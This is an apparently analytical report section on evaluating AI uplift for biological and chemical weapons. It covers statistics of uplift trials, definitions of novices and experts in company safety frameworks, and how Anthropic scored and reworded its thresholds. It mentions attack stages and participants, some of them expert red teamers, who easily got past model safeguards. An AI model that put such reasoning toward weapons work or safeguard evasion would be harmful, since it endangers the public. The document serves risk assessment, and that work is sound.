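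| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: all tasks, Zhang and colleagues | About 5% | Just over 17% | About 3.4 | About +12 points |
| Plans: viability, RAND | Scores, not success rates | Scores, not success rates | None | No significant difference |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks, Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| Laboratory: growing cells, Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.6 points |
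| Laboratory: first attempt, Los Alamos | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | +40 points |
| Laboratory: confirmed protein, Los Alamos | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | +20 points |
| Completing an attack | No data | No data | No data | No data |

The table gives a ratio of about 3.4 for Zhang and colleagues, but their headline figure is 4.16, which seems to be an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. Zhang and colleagues give the margin of error as an odds-ratio interval (2.63 to 6.87), and the underlying percentages also fit an odds ratio. If people had been 4.16 times as accurate, their accuracy would have risen from 5% to about 21%.

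The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracy rates is modest here because success was rare, but it grows quickly as success becomes more common. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 50% to about 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. "Four times more accurate" is therefore a loose description even of this result, and it would be badly misleading for an easier test.

The low starting rate also reflects the scoring. Many of the questions asked people to pick out every correct statement from a list, and a nearly correct selection did not count towards accuracy. This strict marking keeps the control group's score close to zero, so even a small improvement can be a large multiple of it. Zhang and colleagues also measured how close the answers came, and people with AI did better on that measure too, so the gain is not an artifact of the marking, although its size as a ratio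 partly is.

A ratio is useful for comparing the effect of AI across tasks of different difficulty, while a difference shows how many more people succeed. Readers can calculate both from the starting and final rates, but they can't tell from "4.16 times" alone whether accuracy went from 5% to 17% or from 0.05% to 0.2%.

### What "no significant difference" means

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one like it. A result that is not significant can mean that AI has no effect, or that its effect is too small for the trial to detect. Only the margin of error can show how large an effect the trial might have missed.

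The trial by Hong and colleagues has a wide margin of error. For completing all three core tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. As a ratio, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Active Site notes that one or two lucky people could swing the result. If two more people with AI had finished, the success rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without, and AI would have appeared to help.

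The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than predicted. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The forecasters had expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, which the trial makes very unlikely because the interval stops at 6.9. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that is still inside the interval for the ratio. Whether the trial refuted the forecast therefore depends on whether one counts the gain in percentage points or as a ratio.

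After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at least a little at 85.5%. Their paper bases its upper limit on this range, describing effects above about 2.6 times as excluded. The interval for completing all three core tasks, which is a separate estimate, also has an upper end of 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

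According to that estimate, a large effect on this sort of task was unlikely in mid-2025, but a modest benefit was more likely than none. The estimate deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis when the planned one had so little statistical power. The upper limit of the range also applies to average novices using the models of mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, and they expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve.

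### From one stage to a whole attack

Since nobody can measure the effect of AI on attacks, analysts estimate it by dividing an attack into stages. Anterola and colleagues use six stages, from choosing an approach to avoiding detection. If every stage has to succeed, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose a novice has a 0.2 chance of getting through one stage, and the chances at all the other stages multiply to 0.001. The overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance at that one stage to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000. The novice is then four times as likely to succeed, but still has a more than 99.9% chance of failing.

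The main reason to doubt that high scores on biology questions translate into successful attacks is that AI most clearly helps with the stages that depend on information, while the stages that depend on materials, equipment and practical skill keep the overall chance of success low, however good the information becomes. A trial can measure a real and large uplift at one stage even if that overall chance remains tiny.

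But a tiny chance of success may still matter. If each success would cause a million casualties, the expected number per attempt in this example rises from 200 to 800. It is accurate to say both that the chance has barely changed and that the expected harm has quadrupled. Which description should guide a decision depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, small gains at many stages can also raise the overall chance more than a large gain at one. An AI that made success one and a half times as likely at each of five stages would multiply the overall chance by about 7.6, while an AI that quadrupled the chance at a single stage would multiply it by 4. The small gains that Hong and colleagues found at many steps could therefore produce a substantial overall gain, if they are real and if they extend to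 the stages that nobody has tested.

There are also good reasons to think that a simple product can make an attack look less likely than it is. One is that some stages have substitute routes. A person who fails by one route can try another, so the stage fails only if every route fails. If three routes each have a 0.1 chance of working, and their successes are independent, the chance of getting through the stage is

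1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271

An analyst who counted only one route would have entered 0.1. If this stage was one of those that multiplied to 0.001 in the example, correcting its value raises their product to 0.00271 and the overall chance with AI from 0.0008 to about 0.0022. Anterola and colleagues think two of their six stages may work like this, though they describe the number of usable substitutes as a contested judgment. Having three routes instead of one helps little if they all depend on the same missing skill.

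A second reason is that people who succeed at one stage are more likely than others to succeed at the next. In the laboratory trial's group without AI, 55% succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. Multiplying those rates gives about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three, more than five times as many. Part of the gap arises because only people who had grown cells could attempt the virus, so the 12% already takes success with cells into account. The rest suggests that the same capable people did well at several tasks. Multiplying average success rates from separate studies will therefore give too low a number. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining the chance of success at each stage as the chance for someone who has completed the earlier ones, and by treating different kinds of attacker separately.

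The figure of 0.001 for the other stages could also change. Anterola and colleagues cite laboratory automation and AI systems that guide people through practical work as signs that the physical barriers are weakening, although none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon. They conclude that the protection these barriers give is an assumption that will hold only for a limited time and should be monitored. Their list of available tests includes none for the stage of releasing an agent, so the usual measurements of uplift would not show whether that barrier had weakened.

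## Who counts as a novice?

The chance of completing any stage of an attack depends on who attempts it, so a claim about novices is incomplete unless it describes them. In this debate, the word rarely has its everyday meaning of a complete beginner. OpenAI's definition requires some technical background, and half of the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological fields.

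To make the definitions easier to compare, the last column of each table below shows whether an invented graduate fits the description. The graduate is 23, has a bachelor's degree in chemistry and has spent hundreds of hours in chemistry laboratories, but has never grown cells or assembled DNA. They use chatbots every day, live on an ordinary salary and have no accomplices.

### The people named in company frameworks

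OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon each describe the person or group that a dangerous model would help.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the wording limits | The chemistry graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors: "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Training | Yes, if chemistry is relevant |
| OpenAI, Critical | "An expert", or nobody, if the model can do all the work itself | Expertise | No |
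| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Formal education | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Money, education and teamwork | Only as a member of such a team |
| Google DeepMind, main CBRN threshold | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Money | Yes |
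| Amazon, CBRN threshold | A "non-subject matter expert" | Knowledge of the subject | Yes for biology, doubtful for chemical weapons |

OpenAI's phrase "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" could set a minimum or a maximum level of expertise. As a minimum, it would include professors of virology. OpenAI presumably means people whose background is only basic, because its Critical threshold deals with experts separately. On either reading, the definition leaves out people with no technical background. A model that could guide a complete beginner would presumably still reach the High threshold, because it could also guide someone with a little training. But a model can reach that threshold even if it can't help someone who knows no science.

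The word "relevant" is harder to interpret, because the same threshold covers biological and chemical weapons. A chemistry graduate's background is basic at best for biology but rather more than basic for chemistry. Chemistry graduates in a test could therefore count as novices for biological weapons and as semi-skilled for chemical weapons.

OpenAI repeats the definition word for word in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses looser wording in a post on its website, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which warns that models could help "people with minimal expertise" to recreate biological threats. The graduate has minimal expertise in virology but much more than a minimal technical background.

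Some researchers use "novice" for people with less training than OpenAI's definition requires. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level training in biology may benefit from AI more than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI uses "novice" for people who have that training.

Anthropic's CB-1 is easier to apply because it gives an example, an undergraduate STEM degree, but people with such degrees vary widely. A mathematics graduate may never have measured liquid with a pipette, while a microbiology graduate may have spent several summers growing bacteria. These two probably differ more in skills relevant to making a biological weapon than the microbiology graduate and a doctoral student do.

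CB-2 involves two levels of skill, the team's and that of the world-leading specialist whom the model replaces. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that there might be only hundreds of such specialists. The team might include people with recent doctorates from leading universities, so a person with a doctorate can be among those who need help. In OpenAI's 2024 study, by contrast, a doctorate and professional laboratory experience made someone an expert.

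Google DeepMind's phrase refers to resources, which could be stretched to include staff and equipment, but it sets no level of knowledge. It would cover an unemployed virologist with little money but might exclude a millionaire who had never studied science. People who say that Google DeepMind's threshold concerns novices are adding to its wording.

Amazon's term is "non-subject matter expert", which covers anyone without expertise in biological weapons, from a schoolchild to a professor of physics and, arguably, a botanist. Testers have to narrow so broad a category before they can recruit from it, and Gupta and colleagues did this for Amazon by setting limits on education.

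### The people recruited for studies

Researchers need a rule for accepting participants, so they usually define "novice" more precisely than the companies do, but their definitions still differ a great deal from one another.

| Study | Who could take part | How many did | The chemistry graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in growing mammalian cells, cloning DNA or qPCR (a method of measuring genetic material) | 153 | Yes |
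| Zhang and colleagues, written tests | Biology novices, by their own account, from non-STEM backgrounds | 10 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding and design tasks | Biology novices, by their own account, with a STEM background and experience of programming in Python | 47 | Only if able to program |
| Los Alamos | Employees of the national laboratory with no "wet-lab" experience | 10 | Unclear |
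| RAND, 2024 | Small teams that pooled experience of research, biology and language models | Teams, not individuals | Possibly, as one member |
| OpenAI, 2024, students | People with at least one university course in biology | 50 | Only after such a course |
| OpenAI, 2024, experts | People with a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience | 50 | No |

Hong and colleagues capped participants' experience in three kinds of laboratory work but set no limit on education. At least 22 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree. Someone who had spent ten years working as a chemist in industry or looking at bacteria through a microscope could have joined. In practice, most participants had little experience in biology. On a 30-point survey of that experience, 84% scored 10 or less, and the median was 3 in the group without AI and 4 in the group with it.

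Secondary accounts sometimes describe a trial's participants loosely instead of stating the recruitment rule. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post that compares the two trials of February 2026, calls the participants in one of them "153 undergrads". The trial's own figure for undergraduates is 81%, or about 124 people. The error is small, but a reader could conclude that the trial covered students in general, when its rule on laboratory experience excluded any student who had spent a summer growing cells.

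Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments" and relied on participants' self-reports. Most of the ten people in the non-STEM group had studied subjects such as English, film or communications. The "non-STEM" label fits only loosely for two others in the group, a computer science student and a master's student in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience, though neither is a biologist.

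The abstract of the Los Alamos study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describes participants with "no prior wet-lab experience", while the introduction describes them as having "no biology-lab experience". A wet lab is one where people handle liquids, chemicals or living material, so a chemistry graduate who has worked in one would count as a novice only under the second description. Both descriptions would admit a physicist with a doctorate, who is hardly typical of the public. The researchers consider a truly representative group "probably impossible" to recruit, and they recommend recording each participant's background in as much detail as ethical review allows.

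RAND's exercise is often cited in discussions of novices, but its teams combined different kinds of experience. OpenAI's 2024 study is unusual in testing both students and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the study had 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

### Several scales behind one word

These definitions place people on at least five scales: formal education, laboratory experience, skill with AI tools, money, and membership of a team. A person can be high on one and low on another, so which of two people is "more of a novice" depends on the scale chosen. The chemistry graduate is fairly high on education, low on experience of biological work, probably high on skill with AI, and low on money and teamwork. A hospital technician without a degree might be low on education but high on laboratory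 experience.

A little evidence about which scales matter comes from an exploratory analysis by Hong and colleagues, who looked for traits that predicted success at growing cells. Earlier biology experience predicted almost nothing, as people one standard deviation higher in experience had 1.02 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). Non-verbal reasoning, measured by a puzzle test, clearly predicted success, with an odds ratio of 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94).

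That doesn't show that experience is unimportant, because the trial excluded anyone with much of it. The analysis compared people who had done almost nothing with people who had done slightly more. Even so, it shows that novices aren't interchangeable, even when they all pass the same strict recruitment rule. They may also be better than average at reasoning. The 127 participants who took the reasoning test scored about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100 and roughly one person in six scores above 115. None of the definitions in the tables mentions reasoning ability.

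Skill with AI may explain some differences between studies. All participants in the laboratory trial first had four hours of general training in using language models. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of cells or equipment might have helped them. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Heavier users weren't significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so the amount of use is a poor measure of skill.

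Some of the biology novices whom Zhang and colleagues recruited already had experience in testing language models or writing instructions for them. The paper describes its participants as ranging up to "expert red teamers", people who look for ways to make a model misbehave. Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is good evidence that people like them can get dangerous information from a model, but weaker evidence about first-time chatbot users.

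None of the studies in the table selected participants by how much money they had, although Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an attacker's resources. Because the laboratory trials gave everyone the same equipment and materials, their results can't show whether AI lets a poor attacker do what only a rich one could do before.

A group can be skilled even if every member is a novice in most of what it has to do. If the chemistry graduate joins a friend who has spent a year in a microbiology laboratory, neither has learned anything new, but the pair might no longer count as novices. The Los Alamos researchers kept participants apart because they had a lone attacker in mind, and they point out that a study of groups would suit a different threat. Anthropic's CB-1 covers "individuals or groups", but it doesn't explain how to rate a group whose members have different backgrounds.

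Companies and researchers also leave determination out of their definitions of a novice. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and forbade them to study the tasks outside the sessions. That rule kept the comparison fair, but a real attacker could read every evening. A volunteer and an attacker who both start with no experience may differ greatly in skill after two months.

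### Which experts, and which questions?

The meaning of "expert" varies just as much, and many claims about novices depend on it. A common claim is that AI "outperforms experts" or lets novices do so. The evidence often comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise scored 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues add that the model outscored 94% of the virologists.

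The virologists' score of 22% is low partly because the marking was all-or-nothing, so an answer counted only if every statement in the question was marked correctly. In the version of the test Zhang and colleagues gave, each question had between 4 and 10 statements. Blind guessing would succeed about 6% of the time (1 in 16) on a question with four true-or-false statements, and about once in 1,000 attempts on a question with ten.

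Experts and novices also worked under different conditions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, though scientists naturally ask colleagues for help when an experiment fails. Novices had up to 90 minutes, three to six times as long. The novices who outscored the experts therefore had the advantage of extra time as well as AI.

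The study also had no group of experts with AI, so its virology test results cover only novices with AI, novices without AI, and experts without AI. These results show that AI can bring a novice's written answers up to the standard of an expert working alone and quickly. They can't show that AI closes the gap between novices and experts, because experts can also use AI and might gain just as much.

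The result also depends on which test the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four tests. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, but not on the fourth, which covered general laboratory methods.

A high score on such a test may be better evidence that a model helps experts than that it helps novices. Hong and colleagues observe that experts write the questions in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a guide to how useful a model would be to beginners. A virologist can describe a problem precisely and notice when part of the answer is wrong, but a beginner may not know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues found that when novices using AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Mistakes like that do no harm on a test but can waste weeks in a laboratory.

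### Should researchers study experts instead?

Some people who follow this research think it concentrates on the wrong group, partly because some past attackers were trained scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in science working on its biological weapons program. The FBI concluded that a senior microbiologist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. These critics worry more about someone who already has some expertise but is held back by a particular gap in knowledge or technique that AI might fill.

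A small proportional gain for a skilled person may also matter more than a large one for a beginner. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 2 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and an expert's from 5% to 6%. The novice's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.06 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the expert, so AI adds about 17 times as many successes per attempt among experts.

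Third, a trial with novices gives a late warning if experts can benefit from a new model before novices can. A company that waits for novices to succeed may have been giving dangerous help to people with better training for a year or more.

The simplest reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, and one person in a million in either group would attempt an attack, there would be about 300 would-be attackers without a doctorate and 0.2 with one. At the rates in the last example, AI would add 300 × 0.0006 = 0.18 successes among the novices and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 among the experts. Novices would therefore account for 90 times as much of the added danger as experts.

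That conclusion depends heavily on the novices' tiny chance of success. If practical obstacles made their gain 100 times smaller, the two groups would add about the same number of successes. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely to try and would do no more harm if they succeeded. Both assumptions are doubtful, and people who know how to do something are probably more likely to try it. Even so, the calculation is a good reason not to dismiss research on novices, because a very large group can pose the larger risk even if each member's chance of success is very small.

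Past attacks are also limited evidence about who future attackers will be. The known cases involve trained people, but before AI, people without training had little hope of making a biological weapon. If AI reduces the need for training, future attackers may be different. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and money, and its attempts at biological attacks still failed. That failure fits the worry that AI could supply something skilled people lack, but it also shows how much can go wrong for people far more capable than a novice.

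Experts may not always gain more from a model than novices do. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on the written tests. When a model's answer is already better than an expert's, the user's own knowledge adds less. For now, this applies to written questions. In laboratory work, where someone has to notice that a culture looks wrong, expertise probably still makes a large difference to how much a person gains from AI.

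Testing experts is harder than testing novices. Someone with three years' experience of growing cells and a virology laboratory head with twenty years' experience are both experts, but they aren't equivalent participants. Random assignment balances such differences only if the groups are large, and experts are scarce and expensive. OpenAI did recruit 50 for a 2024 study. By the usual formula, a trial with two groups of 25 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians regard as large. If the gains that matter among experts are small, a trial of that size would probably miss them.

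A crossover design would help. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, half of them starting with AI, and the researchers compare each person's two results. Differences between people then matter much less. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design for their ten non-STEM novices. It is difficult to find two tasks that are equally hard but don't teach the same skill, which people would carry over from the first task to the second. Researchers would also have to measure how quickly or how well experts do a routine procedure, since most can already complete it.

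Company thresholds give little weight to this kind of gain. The lowest of the three CBRN tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". The middle tier is for models that help novices with known threats, and the top tier is for models that help experts with new threats or can do all the work themselves. A model that greatly sped up an expert's work on a known agent but didn't help novices would seem to belong in the lowest tier. Anthropic's thresholds leave a similar gap, because CB-1 concerns people with basic backgrounds and CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Google DeepMind's wording would cover help to such an expert if the expert had a modest budget.

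The gap is smaller in practice, because once a company decides that a model could help novices and turns on its filters, the filters also apply to experts, except for trusted users whom the company exempts. The gap matters most when a model can help a trained person but not yet a beginner, and a trial that recruits only beginners can't identify such a model.

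## How much help is "meaningful", "significant" or "material"?

Once a company has chosen whose abilities matter, it has to decide how much improvement counts. Most companies describe the amount with an adjective or an adverb. OpenAI writes of "meaningful counterfactual assistance", where "counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done without the model. Anthropic writes of systems that "significantly help" people, and Amazon of "material uplift". None of the three companies defines its term with a number.

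| Threshold | Words for the amount of help | What the help has to achieve | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enables novices to create known threats | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help" | Helps people create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute" | Replaces one of a small number of leading specialists | Only a guess at how many such specialists exist ("hundreds") |
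| Google DeepMind, main CBRN threshold | "uplift", with no adjective | Adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Amazon, CBRN threshold | "material uplift" | Enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | None |
| Meta, 2025 framework | "significant uplift" (High), "uniquely enable" (Critical) | Brings a threat scenario closer (High) or makes it possible (Critical) | None |
| xAI, 2025 framework | No threshold for help | The model refuses dangerous requests | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered |

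These words have no agreed order, so nobody can say whether "significant" help is more or less than "meaningful" help. Anthropic uses the two interchangeably. Its policy defines CB-1 with "significantly help", but in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that "could meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background. (The summary also shortens the task from creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it to synthesizing one.)

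"Significant" is also ambiguous. In a framework it means "important", but in a trial it usually means "statistically significant". If AI raised a success rate from 20% to 21.5% in a trial with 10,000 people per group, the gain would be statistically significant, though few people would call it significant help. In the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, first-attempt successes tripled, but the increase was not statistically significant.

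"Material" comes from law and accounting, where a fact is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Its meaning is close to that of "meaningful", which also depends on the decision being made.

The third column of the table often matters more than the second. Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Any help that achieved this would be material, so the word "material" adds very little. A model could quadruple a novice's chance of success, from 2 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, and still be far below the threshold. OpenAI's "enables" works in a similar way, although it's less clear how likely success has to be before a model has enabled it. Anthropic's CB-1 has no such word and only requires a model to help, so the whole threshold depends on "significantly".

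xAI avoids the problem by measuring something else. Its figure of 1 in 20 is easy to check, but it describes how often the model refuses, not how much its answers would help. A model that knew almost nothing about biology could fail that test, and a very capable one could pass it.

### What an outside assessment found

In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, criticized a company for leaving "material uplift" undefined. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they are willing to accept, and their thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

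SaferAI scored what companies had written, so a company with a low score may still test its models carefully. It's also easier to set a risk tolerance for aviation, which has decades of accident records, than for an attack that has never happened. But the criticism is fair, because without a stated tolerance nobody can work out how much help is too much.

A company could put a number on "significant" uplift by deciding how much added risk it will tolerate. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 2 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. The expected number of successes is then 0.002 a year. If the company will accept at most 0.001 more, its model may multiply each group's chance of success by no more than 1.5. If 100 groups a year try, the same tolerance allows a multiple of only 1.05. The right cutoff for uplift therefore depends on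 facts that no trial of a model can measure, such as how many groups attempt attacks. This is one reason companies prefer words like "significant" to numbers.

Anthropic has given a different reason. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, because such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and it now argues case by case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will settle the matter, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

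### OpenAI's ten-point scale

Companies use numbers when they run trials but rarely include them in their frameworks. An early example is OpenAI's 2024 study, which is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Judges scored the written answers of people with and without the model on a ten-point scale.

With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

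These gains are differences in points, not ratios. "Mild" described a gain of less than one point on a ten-point scale, but OpenAI had not defined how large a gain would have to be to count as meaningful. Amazon later set a cutoff of a tenth of the scale, and the experts' gain would have fallen just below it.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its bar for concern. This measures something different from the average. Suppose ten people all score 5 without AI. If AI raises each of them to 7, the average rises by 2 points but nobody reaches the bar. If it raises only one person, to 9, the average rises by just 0.4 but one person passes the bar. If the worry is that a few people will become dangerous, the count is the more useful measure. In OpenAI's study, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 on most tasks, though again the differences weren't statistically significant.

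The choice of 8 was a judgment. A score of 8 meant a good written answer, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was still an open question how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### Anthropic's trials of acquisition plans

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 expresses uplift as a ratio. Groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group's plans scored 25% on average and those of the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

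For this trial, Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 5 times or more would bring significant additional risk and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It based these thresholds on threat modeling, meaning estimates of how attackers might use a model and how much more often they would succeed. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger.

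This is a better basis for a cutoff than an adjective such as "significant", because it derives the test result from the harm. But that derivation is hard, because the 2.53 is a ratio of average marks for written plans, while the risk depends on how often attacks succeed. In a later card, for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

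A ratio of marks also depends on the marking scheme. If the graders had added easy items worth 20 points, which everyone got right, the two groups would have scored 45 and 83 out of 120. The uplift would have fallen from about 2.5 to about 1.8, although the plans would have been just as dangerous. A success rate doesn't have this problem, because zero successes means the same thing in every study.

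The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. The control group in this trial scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times, short of the upper mark of 5. A model could have reached that mark only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

Finally, the groups were too small to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. If each group had nine people and a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.8 to 3.6. So Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below 2.8. The same uncertainty would have applied to a result of 2.0, but a company that looked only at the number would probably have called that a pass.

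### Trials with experts and a mark of 2

Anthropic's next trials concerned a higher threshold, which it then called CBRN-4. In 2025 this threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state programs. Experts with doctorates or equivalent training wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte, a consulting firm, designed the trial and the marking scheme.

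Anthropic preregistered two thresholds and said that meeting either would be an important signal of growing capability. One was an uplift of more than 2x in the average score. The other was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures per protocol, out of a possible 18. A critical failure is a mistake that would probably make the whole protocol useless.

| Model | Average score with the model | Score of the control group | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift in points | Critical failures |
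|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | About 0.31 | 1.32 | About 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | About 0.27 | 1.82 | About 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | About 0.34 | 1.97 | About 0.33 | 5.8 |

The control scores and the gains in points are calculated from Anthropic's other figures. Opus 4.5's users averaged 0.668, just short of the 0.678 or so needed to double the control group's score. A trial with a few dozen experts could not reliably detect a difference of a hundredth of the scale.

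The Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 trials also show how much the choice between ratios and points matters. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, but the gain in points rose by almost half. The ratio rose so little because the control group did better in the second trial. Both groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. But extra time also helps people without a model, so a longer trial can make a ratio of 2 harder to reach. If a control group scored above 0.5, even a perfect score with the model would not double it.

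Anthropic described both thresholds as "highly conservative", meaning that a model could pass them and still be of little use to an attacker, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Experts with Opus 4.5 still averaged nearly six. By that standard, the average protocol in both groups would have failed, so the 1.97 ratio compares two sets of mostly unworkable protocols. Anthropic added that writing a protocol may not predict success in carrying it out. It gave no reason for choosing 2 instead of 1.5 or 3.

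Claude's headline uplift figures come from different trials and can't be compared directly. The 2.53 for Opus 4 is for people planning an acquisition, while the 1.97 for the more capable Opus 4.5 is for experts writing a technical protocol. Each trial had its own control group and marking scheme. The lower figure doesn't show that Claude became less helpful, since Opus 4 scored 1.82 on the same expert task.

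Claude Mythos Preview may have passed the mark for critical failures the following year. *Section 2*, an unofficial set of notes on the model's system card, reports that participants using it averaged 4.3 failures, below the mark of 4.5, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. It also gives averages of 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse at biology than Opus 4.5, so the difference suggests that averages in these trials can shift by about one failure through chance or changes in the trial.

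Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, because it was weak in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. This fits Anthropic's policy of arguing case by case, and Anthropic had called the mark conservative, so a model should pass it before becoming dangerous. But it means that the published numbers are warnings and don't decide the outcome, so an outsider who knew the mark and the result could not have predicted Anthropic's judgment.

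Anthropic has also renamed some of its thresholds. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, a score above 80% on a long set of virology tasks was the "rule-in threshold" for ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards, and a score below 50% ruled the model out. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, six months later, Anthropic called the same 80% a "benchmark of notable capability". The new label commits Anthropic to less, but the threshold also mattered less by then because Anthropic was already applying those safeguards by default to its new leading models.

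Some tests never had a passing score. One is Anthropic's set of "creative biology" questions, on which biologists with doctorates scored 14% in a preliminary trial and Opus 4.5 scored 52%. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set a passing score, and that comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a gradual rise.

### How Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons

The clearest case of a degree word failing to set a usable threshold is "significantly" in CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. In early 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already gave such help if the wording was read literally, and added that even CB-1 was hard to judge. Anthropic did not conclude that those models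 had crossed CB-2, and it replaced the wording on May 26.

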